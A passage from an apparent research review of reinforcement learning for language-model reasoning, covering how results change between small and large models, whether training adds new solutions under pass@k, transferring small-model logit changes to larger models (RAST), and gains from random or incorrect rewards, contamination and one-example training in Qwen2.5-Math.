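Some training choices that seemed interchangeable at 8B mattered for Scout. Higher precision made little difference to the 8B model under the full recipe, but it improved Scout's results. GSPO and CISPO had similar ceilings at 8B, so an 8B study that looked only at final scores would have rated them about equal. However, GSPO runs sometimes collapsed partway through. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint could rescue the 8B model, but it failed on Scout. Scout also differs from the 8B model in architecture, so size may not be the cause.

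The method is also hard to use on an academic budget. Khatri and colleagues leave the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of their fits because early scores often strayed from the curve, particularly in unstable runs. A whole Open-RS run used only about a fifteenth of that. In long, stable runs, starting the fit at 0, 1,500 or 5,000 GPU-hours gave the same ceiling. But a run that ends at 1,500 GPU-hours covers only the early part of the curve, since the standard recipe had made only about 27% of its gain by then.

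The cutoff might come sooner for a small model. Khatri and colleagues chose 1,500 hours because it was roughly one pass through the training problems. If compute is proportional to parameters, a 1.5B model would finish that pass in about 280 hours on the same hardware. JustRL's run was much longer, at 11,500 hours, and its tests found that two popular additions made a 1.5B model stop improving at a lower level. A run that long is enough to compare where methods level off at 1.5B, but most small studies are far shorter.

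A formula that included model size would need to predict both the speed of learning and the ceiling. *Predictable GRPO* (2026) cites a finding by Ghosh and colleagues that rewards in GRPO follow a levelling-off curve across model families and sizes. The time this takes grows with model size to the power 0.3, so a 72B model would take about 3.2 times as long as a 1.5B model to make the same fraction of its total gain. This rule describes only speed. The best clue to the ceiling comes from Shen and colleagues' chess models, where the error in predicting human moves after pretraining was closely related to the score after reinforcement learning. The relationship grew stronger with more reinforcement learning, with a rank correlation of 0.93 at the lowest compute level and 0.99 at the highest. Pretraining error might therefore help predict which model has the higher ceiling, but it doesn't help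 choose between two training methods for the same model.

### A reversal between 1.5B and 7B

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared eight methods on Qwen2.5 instruct models from 0.5B to 7B. The methods included GRPO, supervised fine-tuning, and several that learn from stored pairs of better and worse answers. Of these pair-based methods, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) compares the model with a frozen copy during training, while SimPO does not use a copy. The table gives the GSM8K scores in percent.

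| Method | 1.5B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.2 | 75.8 |
| GRPO | 58.0 | not run |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 49.1 | 83.9 |
| SimPO | 38.7 | 85.8 |

When only answers in the required format counted, SimPO was almost 16 points behind supervised fine-tuning at 1.5B and more than nine points ahead at 7B. Li attributes the reversal to model size. SimPO's large deficit did disappear at 7B, but its lead there came mostly from formatting. A more lenient checker, which extracts a number whatever the format, gives the 7B models about 80.9% for SimPO and 80.3% for supervised fine-tuning, effectively a tie on 1,319 test questions.

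The 7B ranking has other weaknesses. Li trained the 7B models with LoRA but updated all the weights in most of the smaller ones. A test at 3B found little difference between the two methods, but Li could not repeat it at 7B. A software bug gave repeated runs the same data order, so the 7B repeats were identical and don't measure chance variation. Li did not run GRPO above 1.5B, so the study can't show whether GRPO's lead at that size would hold in larger models.

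Li's 1.5B results and Khatri and colleagues' 8B results seem to conflict on which loss function works best. At 1.5B, the usual token-by-token GRPO loss scored 58.0%, GSPO 39.6% and CISPO only 5.2%, while at 8B both GSPO and CISPO beat a token-by-token loss. Different settings are a more likely explanation than model size. Li restricted CISPO's ratio to between 0.8 and 1.2, whereas Khatri and colleagues set no lower limit and tried upper limits of 4 to 8. They also found that GSPO worked well only when its limits were of the right order of magnitude.

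*Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) tests AdaPrefix-GRPO, a variant of GRPO that gives the model the beginning of a worked solution and adjusts how much it reveals. This helps on hard problems, where all the answers in a group might otherwise be wrong. The variant beat plain GRPO on the Qwen3 models tested, but the gain shrank as the models got larger, as one would expect, since larger models have fewer all-wrong groups. A 0.6B model trained with AdaPrefix-GRPO scored 41.8% on held-out problems, while a 1.7B model trained with plain GRPO scored 30.1%.

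### Learning rates for larger models

A fair comparison at a new model size needs a suitable learning rate for each method, and testing several rates on a 72B model is expensive. Researchers would therefore like a rule for adjusting the small model's rate for use on the larger model, but the rules published so far conflict.

*From log π to π* (2026) derives a learning-rate rule for models of 1.5B, 7B and 14B. It assumes that the random variation in each parameter's gradient is the same at every model size, and it requires the total variation in an update to stay constant. Under these conditions, the learning rate should be inversely proportional to the square root of the number of parameters. A 14B model would use about a third of the 1.5B model's rate, and a 72B model about a seventh.

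The company Thinking Machines gives a different formula for the learning rate in *SL hyperparams*, based on a model's hidden size, which is the number of values that represent each token inside the model. The rate is inversely proportional to hidden size raised to the power 0.0775 for Qwen models and 0.781 for Llama models. Hidden size rises from 1,536 in the 1.5B Qwen2.5 model to 8,192 in the 72B one, so the rate should fall by only about 12%. It should fall by about two thirds from the 1B Llama 3 model to the 70B one. If the formula is right, a rate chosen on a small Qwen model would work almost unchanged on a large one, but a rate chosen on a small Llama model would be much too high for a large one.

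Thinking Machines tested the formula on supervised fine-tuning, and its guide *RL Hyperparameters* recommends it for reinforcement learning only as a starting point. The formula sets the learning rate ten times as high for LoRA as for full training. Li used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ for both full training at 1.5B and LoRA at 7B, where supervised fine-tuning gained only 0.6 points. That rate may have been too low for LoRA at 7B, although at 3B it produced nearly equal gains with LoRA and full training.

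## Whether training adds new solutions or makes old ones likelier

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning lets a model solve problems it could not solve before, or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve. An Nvidia team reported in 2025 that prolonged training, which it called ProRL, gave a 1.5B model new solutions. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that models without reinforcement learning, mostly of 7B to 32B, overtook their trained versions when both had enough attempts. Model size may not explain the difference, because the studies also differed in starting model, tasks and length of training. Later tests of the ProRL model resolved much of the disagreement.

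A language model gives every token some probability, so in principle it could write any answer, and no solution is strictly new to it. Researchers therefore compare pass@k before and after reinforcement learning, with k in the hundreds or thousands, and whether a solution counts as new depends on k. A model that solves a problem once in 5,000 attempts will probably fail at k = 128 but almost certainly succeed at k = 16,384.

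### Two different experiments

ProRL started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same group, reports that ProRL's second version ran for 3,000 steps with 16 answers per problem. The tasks covered mathematics, code, science, instruction following and Reasoning Gym, a collection of computer-generated puzzles. The recipe filtered groups of answers as DAPO does. It also periodically reset the reference copy that limits the model's drift, to keep the model exploring.

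Yue and colleagues mainly tested published SimpleRL-Zoo models, which other researchers had trained with GRPO on two sets of mathematics problems. These included Qwen2.5 models of 7B, 14B and 32B and an 8B Llama, none of them distilled. They sampled up to 128 answers per problem on the larger tests and up to 1,024 on AIME24 and AMC23. The trained models solved more problems than their base models when each gave one answer per problem, but with more answers the base models caught up and passed them on every benchmark. On Minerva, a set of 272 university-level science and mathematics problems, the 32B base model led by about nine percentage points at 128 answers per problem.

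They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others. The table gives the results in percent.

| GRPO steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

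Most of the drop in pass@256 on new problems came after step 150, when pass@1 on those problems had nearly stopped rising. At 128 problems per step, the model had gone through its 2,000 training problems about 29 times by the end of training. Tan and colleagues saw results worsen beyond 25 repetitions in their 7B runs, so the small training set may explain part of the drop.

The starting model also matters. Yue and colleagues found that DeepSeek's distilled 7B model had much higher pass@k than the model it came from, at both small and large k. ProRL's base was distilled the same way, so it may already have gained solutions that an ordinary 1.5B model lacks. But DeepCoder-14B, which was also trained from a distilled model, still fell behind that model on programming problems at high k.

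### The ProRL model with thousands of attempts

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), four of whom had worked on ProRL, tested the ProRL models and their base with up to 16,384 attempts per question in *The Invisible Leash?*. They also tested 7B and 14B models. They counted the questions that only the trained model solved (gained) and those that only its base solved (lost).

| Trained model | Size | Solved by both | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
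|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL, version 1 | 1.5B | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL, version 2 | 1.5B | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron | 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron | 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

Every model lost more questions than it gained. The second ProRL version solved 5.7% of the questions its base had failed, compared with just over 4% for the two 7B models, so its prolonged training gave only a small advantage. On mathematics, the first version gained 5 questions and lost 56, which agrees with Yue and colleagues. At k = 8,192, the first version solved 25 of the 30 AIME24 questions, and its base solved 28.

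The larger models lost fewer of the questions that their base models could solve. The ProRL models lost 6% to 7%, the 7B models 2% to 3%, and the 14B models about 1%. Size could be the reason, but the training recipes also differed, and the 14B models had fewer attempts and skipped one of the programming tests.

Some gains and losses are due to chance. If a model solves a question once in 8,192 attempts on average, there is a 47% chance that one of two separate sets of 8,192 attempts will include a solution and the other won't. Chance alone could explain Phi-4's 16 gains and 23 losses, but not ProRL's 48 gains and 175 losses.

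These totals leave out Reasoning Gym, where ProRL did best. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL solved 96% of questions in one attempt and its base model solved 12%, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a leg-counting task, ProRL solved 28% in one attempt and the base model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts the base model solved 40% and ProRL 30%. On three other tasks, including graph colouring with 20 vertices, ProRL was still ahead at the largest number of attempts tested.

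These three puzzles are the best evidence for new solutions, though answer format may account for some of ProRL's lead over the base model. Wu and colleagues found that the base model often gave answers in a form that the Reasoning Gym checker rejected, while ProRL had been trained on the expected form. They clarified the prompts and made the checker more flexible. The original ProRL evaluation did neither, so its reported gains on these puzzles were probably too large.

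The ProRL model behaves much like the larger ones on mathematics, and its lasting gains are on puzzles that its base model rarely solved. This suggests that the difference in tasks is important, and Cheng, Huang and colleagues found that the training mixture can raise or lower pass@k at a single model size. None of these studies tested the effect of size directly by applying the ProRL recipe to both a small and a large model.

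### Why training loses solutions

Training can only reward answers that the model samples. A correct approach with a 1% chance of appearing in each answer will usually be missing from a group of 16 answers, but it will be missing from only 0.6% of groups of 512. When it is missing, it may become less likely if other correct answers in the group gain probability.

Liu and colleagues analyse this for a single simplified update and show that the harm from unsampled tokens shrinks as the number of samples grows. They then continued training the second ProRL model. With 16 answers per problem, its mathematics scores levelled off and later fell, while with 512 they kept rising. ProRL's limit was therefore partly due to its settings. Average scores can rise without the model regaining the ability to solve the problems it had lost, but Yue and colleagues did find that pass@128 improved slightly when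 they raised the number of answers per problem from 8 to 32.

Supervised training from the same starting model can avoid the loss of coverage. Wu and colleagues compared it with DAPO on one 7B model and one dataset. With one attempt per problem on Minerva, the DAPO model solved 41% and the supervised model 36%. With 256 attempts, the supervised model solved 67% and the DAPO model 55%. The starting model solved 63% with 256 attempts, so supervised training had widened its coverage and DAPO had narrowed it.

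### Correct reasoning and lucky answers

Lucky guesses can also inflate high-k scores on mathematics. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would solve about 64% of the questions at k = 1,024 and nearly all at k = 8,192. Language models don't guess uniformly, but an untrained model that tries many different answers has more chances to guess correctly.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore count an answer only if its reasoning is also correct. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, uses the usual pass@k formula but replaces the number of correct answers with the number that are correct for valid reasons. (CoT stands for chain of thought, the written reasoning.)

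They compared Qwen2.5-32B with the DAPO model trained from it. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up, as Yue and colleagues had found for this pair. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 up to k = 1,024. Because both measures were applied to the same pair, differences in model size or training can't explain the opposite results.

The advantage was small on MATH-500 and AMC23, where the untrained model soon found valid solutions, and absent on Minerva, which contains many physics problems. The measure depends on an 8B model that judged each solution several times. Wen and colleagues checked some of its hardest judgements by hand but acknowledge that it makes mistakes.

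They attribute the improvement to valid reasoning reaching the right answer more often than invalid reasoning. Suppose that 20% of a model's solutions are valid, that valid ones are right 90% of the time and that invalid ones are right 10% of the time. The mean reward is then 0.26 and the standard deviation about 0.44. In a large group, GRPO gives valid solutions an average advantage of 1.46 and invalid ones −0.36, so training favours valid reasoning on average. But a correct answer reached through invalid reasoning gets the same positive advantage as one reached through valid reasoning. Wen and colleagues found that many correct answers to easy training questions still had flawed reasoning late in training, even though the model answered most of those questions correctly.

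Lucky guesses don't fully explain why untrained models overtake trained ones when both get many attempts. Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning behind a 7B model's correct answers to the hardest AIME24 problems it could solve. The untrained model had at least one valid solution for five out of six, leaving aside one unclear case. That is a small sample, but results on programming problems, whose tests are much harder to pass by guessing, also suggest that luck isn't the whole explanation. Across the three programming sets that Wu and colleagues used, the first ProRL version solved 16 problems that the untrained model didn't, and failed to solve 37 that the untrained model did.

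### Likelier steps can make a new solution

The two sides of the dispute are less opposed than they seem, because a solution has many steps. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of success falls exponentially with the length of the reasoning. If a problem needs ten steps and a model gets each right half the time, it solves the problem in about 0.1% of attempts. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 80%, that rises to 11%. Over 256 attempts (k = 256), the chance of at least one success rises from 22% to almost 100%. Training can therefore make a problem that usually looked unsolvable look easy without teaching the model any new kind of step.

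*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that the untrained model had failed in all 256 attempts. A fair number became solvable during training, but a growing number of other problems stopped being solvable. Updating the model only on the hardest group of training problems raised its pass@256 on difficult tests above the untrained model's.

Some of those first successes would have occurred without training. A model with a 0.2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 60% chance of failing all 256 attempts, and then a 40% chance of solving it at least once in another 256. The rise in total pass@256 is better evidence because it doesn't depend on selecting problems that the model may have failed by chance before training.

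### RAST: adding a small model's changes to a large one

If reinforcement learning mostly makes existing steps likelier, it may make similar changes at every model size. Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *RAST*, tested this by training no large model at all. At each token they run a large untrained model, a small untrained model and the trained version of the small one. Each model gives every token a score, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. RAST computes

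$$P = \text{softmax}\big[L_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,(S_{\text{RL}} - S_{\text{base}})\big]$$

where L_base holds the large model's scores, S_RL and S_base hold those of the small model after and before training, and λ sets the strength of the change. Ouyang and colleagues used λ = 1 for their main results.

Here is an invented example with three possible next tokens.

| | "so" | "thus" | "check" |
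|---|---|---|---|
| Large model's score | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Small model's score before training | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Small model's score after training | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Change in the small model | 0.0 | −0.5 | +2.0 |
| New score for the large model | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Probability before RAST | 63% | 23% | 14% |
| Probability after RAST | 35% | 8% | 57% |

The change of +2 multiplies the odds of "check" against "so" by e², or about 7.4. RAST has the most influence where the large model is undecided, because the same change does little where the model is already confident. For example, if the favoured token led "check" by seven points before the change, it would still have over 99% of the two tokens' combined probability afterwards.

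Ouyang and colleagues compared RAST with training the large model directly, and measured what share of the gain RAST recovered. On MATH-500, for example, the untrained 32B model scored 68.6% and the directly trained one 81.3%. RAST with changes from a 14B model reached 80.7%, which is 95% of the gain. The table gives averages over six mathematics tests. Its last column shows the result of the same calculation for the trained small model on its own.

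| Large model | Source of the changes | Gain recovered by RAST | Gain matched by the trained small model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 1.5B | 45% | not reported |
| 14B | 1.5B | 37% | not reported |
| 32B | 1.5B | 27% | not reported |
| 14B | 7B | 84% | 69% |
| 32B | 7B | 63% | 30% |
| 32B | 14B | 85% | 65% |

(The 27% is recalculated from the scores, because the paper prints 84.1% for one test where its own formula gives 32.5%.)

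The changes from a 1.5B model helped larger models at every size, but the larger the model, the less they recovered of the gain from direct training. These figures may be too low because a prompt mismatch put the 1.5B source at a disadvantage. Even so, they suggest that a 1.5B model learns only part of what direct training teaches a 32B model.

The last column makes the higher recovery rates less impressive. A trained 14B model already does better on these tests than an untrained 32B one, so much of the "recovered" gain was available without RAST. RAST beat the trained small model on every test in all three combinations that allow the comparison, but only by one to three points on average. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that combining models may itself make the answers more varied, which could produce some of this improvement even if the two sizes learned different things.

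The RAST paper also offers more direct evidence of a shared effect. When the untrained 32B model was given solutions from the trained one, its top choice for the next token matched 95.2% of the time. The differences were concentrated in words that begin a check, a correction or a new approach. RAST raised agreement to 96.4%, removing about a quarter of the mismatches. It recovered more of the gain when training had changed the two model sizes in more similar ways. These results support some shared behaviour, but high agreement alone is weak evidence because most tokens in a mathematical solution are easy to predict from the preceding text.

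### One tokeniser and one family

RAST adds scores for each token number, so the models' tokenisers, which split text into numbered tokens, must all use the same numbering. The Qwen2.5 models meet this requirement, and they also have similar designs and pretraining data. The trained models also came from the same project, SimpleRL-Zoo, so the similar changes could reflect shared training rather than a general property of reinforcement learning.

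Ouyang and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama, adding an 8B model's changes to a 70B model. Accuracy rose from 56% to 82% on GSM8K, but by only 1 to 7 points on the other five benchmarks. They had no directly trained 70B model for comparison, so it is unknown how much of the gain from direct training this method recovered. Both models again came from the same family. *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* (2025) uses the same kind of addition to transfer long reasoning and reports that it also works across families.

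Later methods train the large model to adopt the changes that reinforcement learning made to the small one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to a distilled 1.5B model, then transferred the changes to a 7B model in a short training run. This was faster than training the 7B model directly and gave better results, though the benefit depended on which 1.5B checkpoint was used. *Waypoint-OPD* (2026) used a related method to transfer changes from a 4B Qwen3 model to 8B, 14B and 30B models, but only within that family, where the tokenisers are compatible.

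*Allspark* (Liang, Wang and Liang, 2026) avoids the tokeniser problem by having the models communicate in text. A trained small model and an untrained large one take turns writing the reasoning, and the large one gives the final answer. Accuracy improved within and across model families, though the benefit varied with the settings. The method is useful for reusing a small model's training, but the result is weaker evidence that the two models would learn the same things, because the small model may only be contributing correct steps.

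## Gains from random, wrong or very few training signals

Qwen2.5-Math models improve on mathematics tests even when the reward is random or is given for wrong answers, or when the training set is a single problem. Most models from other families improve little or get worse under the same conditions. This is a serious problem for small-model research, much of which uses Qwen2.5, because a new training method can seem to work when almost any training would have raised the score. The gains come mostly from what the models learned in pretraining, though researchers still disagree about the details.

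### Five rewards and ten models

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on one set of mathematics problems and changed only the reward. The standard reward went to correct answers. The majority-vote reward treated the most common of 64 answers from the untrained model as correct. The format reward went to any response with an answer in a box, right or wrong. For the incorrect reward, they kept only problems on which the majority answer was wrong and rewarded that answer. For the random reward, a coin toss decided whether each response was rewarded.

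The untrained model scored 49.4% on MATH-500. The table shows how much it gained in 300 steps.

| Reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | 27.1 |
| Incorrect answers | 24.1 |
| Random | 21.4 |
| Format only | 13.8 |

Chandak and colleagues thought this paper's starting score looked too low, so the gains in the table may be too large. The comparison between rewards doesn't depend on the starting score, though, and correct rewards beat random ones by only eight points. Correct rewards had a clearer advantage on the 2025 AIME, whose questions are newer than the models. The other rewards changed the score there by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

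The 1.5B version of the model gained less from random rewards. It began to improve only after about 100 steps and gained 4.9 points on AMC problems. Shao and colleagues suggest that larger models retain more from pretraining that such rewards can bring out.

Shao and colleagues then trained eight more models: the general-purpose Qwen2.5 at 1.5B and 7B, four Llama models of 3B and 8B, and two versions of OLMo2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Both general-purpose Qwen models clearly improved with every reward except the random one, even with the reward for incorrect answers. The OLMo models made significant gains only with correct rewards. With random and incorrect rewards, the Llama models mostly stayed the same or got worse. They also tried two published methods that need few or no correct answers, and found the same differences between model families.

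### A habit of writing code

Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 answers. It could not run the code, so it predicted the output itself, and it was right far more often with code than without. The table compares this behavior across models. The last column shows how the untrained model's score changed when Shao and colleagues forced every answer to begin with a sentence announcing a Python solution.

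| Model | Score before training | Answers with code | Accuracy with code | Accuracy without code | Change when forced to use Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.2% | 53.6% | 52.6% | 17.2% | +24.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4% | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.0% | +15.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.0% | 0% | – | 3.0% | +10.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.6% | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% | −19.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 36.8% | 0% | – | 36.8% | −28.6 |
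| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.8% | 0% | – | 36.8% | −21.6 |
| OLMo2-7B | 9.0% | 0% | – | 9.0% | −1.2 |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 21.4% | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% | −2.8 |

(The paper's own table lists 35.0% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B without code, but the 28.0% in its text is the figure that fits the overall score.)

Training with random rewards gradually raised the share of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers that contained code to 95.6%. Averaged over the different rewards, 58% of the model's accuracy gain came from questions on which it switched from words to code, compared with 79% for the 1.5B version. The general model, Qwen2.5-7B, was less accurate when it used code than when it used words, and 94% of its gain came from questions on which it switched from code to words.

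Forcing the 7B mathematics model to open its answers with Python raised its score by 15 points without any training, which is good evidence that the habit of using Python matters. But that habit can't be the only cause of the gains. When Shao and colleagues withheld the reward from any answer containing Python, the format reward stopped helping. The incorrect reward still raised MATH-500 scores by as much as before, though it helped less on AMC and AIME. Training may also have strengthened other useful habits, such as not repeating the same text until the answer reaches the length limit.

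### Test problems in the pretraining data

Models may have improved with random or incorrect rewards because they had already seen the test problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, checked for this contamination by giving models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem to see whether they could reconstruct the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did so for 54.6% of the problems and Llama-3.1-8B for only 3.8%, according to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026). Wu and colleagues then wrote a program to generate new arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Correct rewards gave steady gains on these problems, but random or incorrect rewards did not.

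Qwen2.5 was almost certainly trained on much of MATH-500, but it is less clear whether it reproduces memorised answers. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B still solved familiar benchmark questions after they changed the numbers, which it couldn't have done by repeating a memorised answer. When they put the same problem in a different story, however, the model stopped writing code. It may have memorised a method for problems that look like these rather than their answers.

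Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, argue that gains from incorrect rewards come from memorised answers. They tracked perplexity, which is low when a model assigns a text high probability, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on such rewards. Its perplexity on MATH-500 answers fell, but its perplexity on the full text, including the question, rose. In Llama and OLMo, both measures rose. They also copied internal activations from the trained Qwen model into the original, layer by layer, and traced the effect to a group of middle layers. They could strengthen or weaken the gain on contaminated tests by scaling some neurons in those layers.

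These experiments depend on how the researchers chose the "leaked" questions. They counted any question that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards, which would include questions it newly solved by writing code. On LiveMathBench, an uncontaminated test, accuracy rose slightly, and the model improved on the same questions under correct, incorrect and random rewards. Yan and colleagues attribute this to better formatting and to abilities the model already had.

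The effect of contamination on test scores also changes during pretraining, so knowing that a model was trained on a test's questions is not enough to say how much its score is inflated. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* describes an experiment in which researchers pretrained Qwen2.5 models (0.5B and 1.5B) and Google's Gemma 3 models (1B and 4B) on a further 25 billion tokens. The first 2 billion included five copies of the test questions from two benchmarks. Scores on those benchmarks jumped, then gradually fell back as the models trained on clean text.

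### Clipping and the variety of answers

Neither the habit of writing code nor contamination explains why random rewards would strengthen any behavior. Correct and incorrect answers both have an average advantage of zero under these rewards, so the updates should cancel out over time.

Shao and colleagues suggest that gains from random rewards come from GRPO's clipping of large updates. With a limit of 20%, one update can raise a token's probability from 50% to 60%, but only from 1% to 1.2%. Clipping may therefore favour what the model already tends to write. When they removed clipping in three ways, Qwen2.5-Math-7B didn't improve in 650 steps. But in other unclipped runs, with different random seeds, performance rose or fell by chance.

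Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the experiment several times and got nearly the opposite result. Their unclipped runs often improved, and some clipped runs declined. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and by their estimate the ordinary part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. The abstract of *Spurious Rewards*, revised in February 2026, still attributes the gains to clipping. The results depend so much on the seed that a handful of runs from either team can't establish whether that explanation is right.

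Chen and colleagues found that clipping makes a model's answers less varied. They measured variety by entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible answers. Under random rewards, entropy fell with clipping and rose without it, but accuracy could improve in both cases. On harder problems from past AIME contests, Qwen2.5-Math-7B made no lasting progress. Less variety is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a gain in accuracy.

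Their own explanation is that random rewards do less harm to stronger models. Suppose that n of the G answers in a group are correct. The expected loss of useful signal, compared with correct rewards, is

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta] = \frac{n\,(G-n)}{G}$$

With 16 answers, the formula gives a loss of 4 when eight are correct and 3 when either four or twelve are correct, so it doesn't show that weak models lose more. The loss equals the whole signal that correct rewards would have given, so on average random rewards provide no signal to raise accuracy. The formula describes how much random rewards disturb training, but the improvement must come from something else.

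The experiments are more persuasive than the formula. A Llama 8B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of training on random rewards without clipping, before the run broke down at around step 150. It also improved with clipping. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B made no comparable gain. Chen and colleagues conclude that the effect is not specific to Qwen and that contamination doesn't explain it. The first conclusion seems right, but the second is weaker because they also report that both Llama and the teacher model had been exposed to MATH-500. The distilled model also writes long answers, so some of its gain may have come from finishing more answers within the 8,192-token limit.

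### The same model before and after better data

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) kept the number of parameters fixed by comparing two saved copies of one model, OLMo-2-7B. The first was saved at the end of ordinary pretraining, after 3.9 trillion tokens of mostly web text. The second was trained on only 5 billion more tokens of mid-training data, a selected mixture of high-quality and task-focused text. The researchers collected each copy's answers to computer-generated arithmetic problems and assigned random rewards to them. They then trained both copies on the same sets of answers and rewards, with 16 runs for each combination of copy and set.

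| Copy that wrote the answers | Copy that trained on them | Starting score | Best final score | Mean gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before mid-training | Before | 2.5% | 9.5% | 0.6 |
| Before mid-training | After | 13.5% | 80.0% | 4.5 |
| After mid-training | Before | 2.5% | 14.0% | 2.9 |
| After mid-training | After | 13.5% | 57.0% | 13.7 |

The copy with the better data gained more from identical training, so the quality of the answers can't fully explain the gains. Leaked test answers can't either, since the problems were new. One run produced most of the average gain in its row. It reached 80%, a gain of 66.5 points, which accounts for 4.2 points of the 4.5-point mean across 16 runs. The other 15 runs changed little. Random rewards sometimes improve a model greatly, and seem more likely to do so when pretraining has already supplied the skill, but they are unreliable in any single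 run.

Another experiment supports the same reading. Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens and trained a slightly later copy of the model on them, again with random rewards. When the prompt kept its instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, the best of 32 runs improved from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. When the whole prompt was random, no score exceeded 23%. The instruction was apparently enough to make the model write in a mathematical style that training could strengthen.

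Correct rewards also worked much better after more pretraining. Two copies of OLMo both started at 3.5%, but in their best runs the one with less pretraining reached 8.5% and the one with more reached 55%. Models with the same test score before training can therefore differ greatly in how much they improve.

### Training on one problem

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, filled every batch with 128 copies of a single problem. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose from 36.0% to 73.6% on MATH-500, the same score it reached with 1,209 problems. The table gives averages over six mathematics tests, in percent.

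| Model | Before training | One problem | 1,209 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.6 | 35.7 | 35.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.4 | 40.2 | 42.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5 | 19.0 | 19.8 |

Training on one problem worked almost as well as training on 1,209 in all three models, but Llama improved little with either. The distilled DeepSeek 1.5B model was in between, gaining 6.9 points from one problem and 10.5 from sixteen.

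One of the problems asks for a wind speed, and the correct answer is the cube root of 2,048, or about 12.70. The dataset wrongly gives 12.8. Wang and colleagues tried other reference answers for this problem and also removed parts of the training objective. These are the MATH-500 scores for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B at the best checkpoint of each run.

| Training | MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| None | 36.0% |
| Reference answer 12.8 | 74.8% |
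| Reference answer 12.7 | 73.4% |
| Reference answer 4, which the model sometimes gives | 57.0% |
| Reference answer 929725 | 64.4% |
| No reward, other terms kept | 65.4% |
| No reward, other terms kept except the one for varied answers | 39.0% |

The model had practically no chance of answering 929725, so it got almost no signal from the reward. It still gained 28 points, about three quarters of the full improvement (from 36.0% to 74.8%). The gain came from a small extra term that encourages varied word choice, and nearly all of it disappeared when Wang and colleagues removed that term. More variety helped here, but in some of Chen and colleagues' runs accuracy rose as variety fell.

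Much of this gain may come from a change of format. Before training, the model sometimes repeated a phrase until it ran out of space and never gave an answer. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that fixing such faults accounts for a large part of the gain from many single problems and from the full set. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 51.7% for the same untrained model, which would cut the headline gain from 38 points to 22. The comparison between reference answers is more reliable. Compared with training without a reward, rewarding the answer 12.8 raised the score by about nine points, and rewarding 4 lowered it by about eight. The model therefore does learn something from the reward, but far less than the before-and-after scores suggest.

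### Eight problems, wrong labels and self-made rewards

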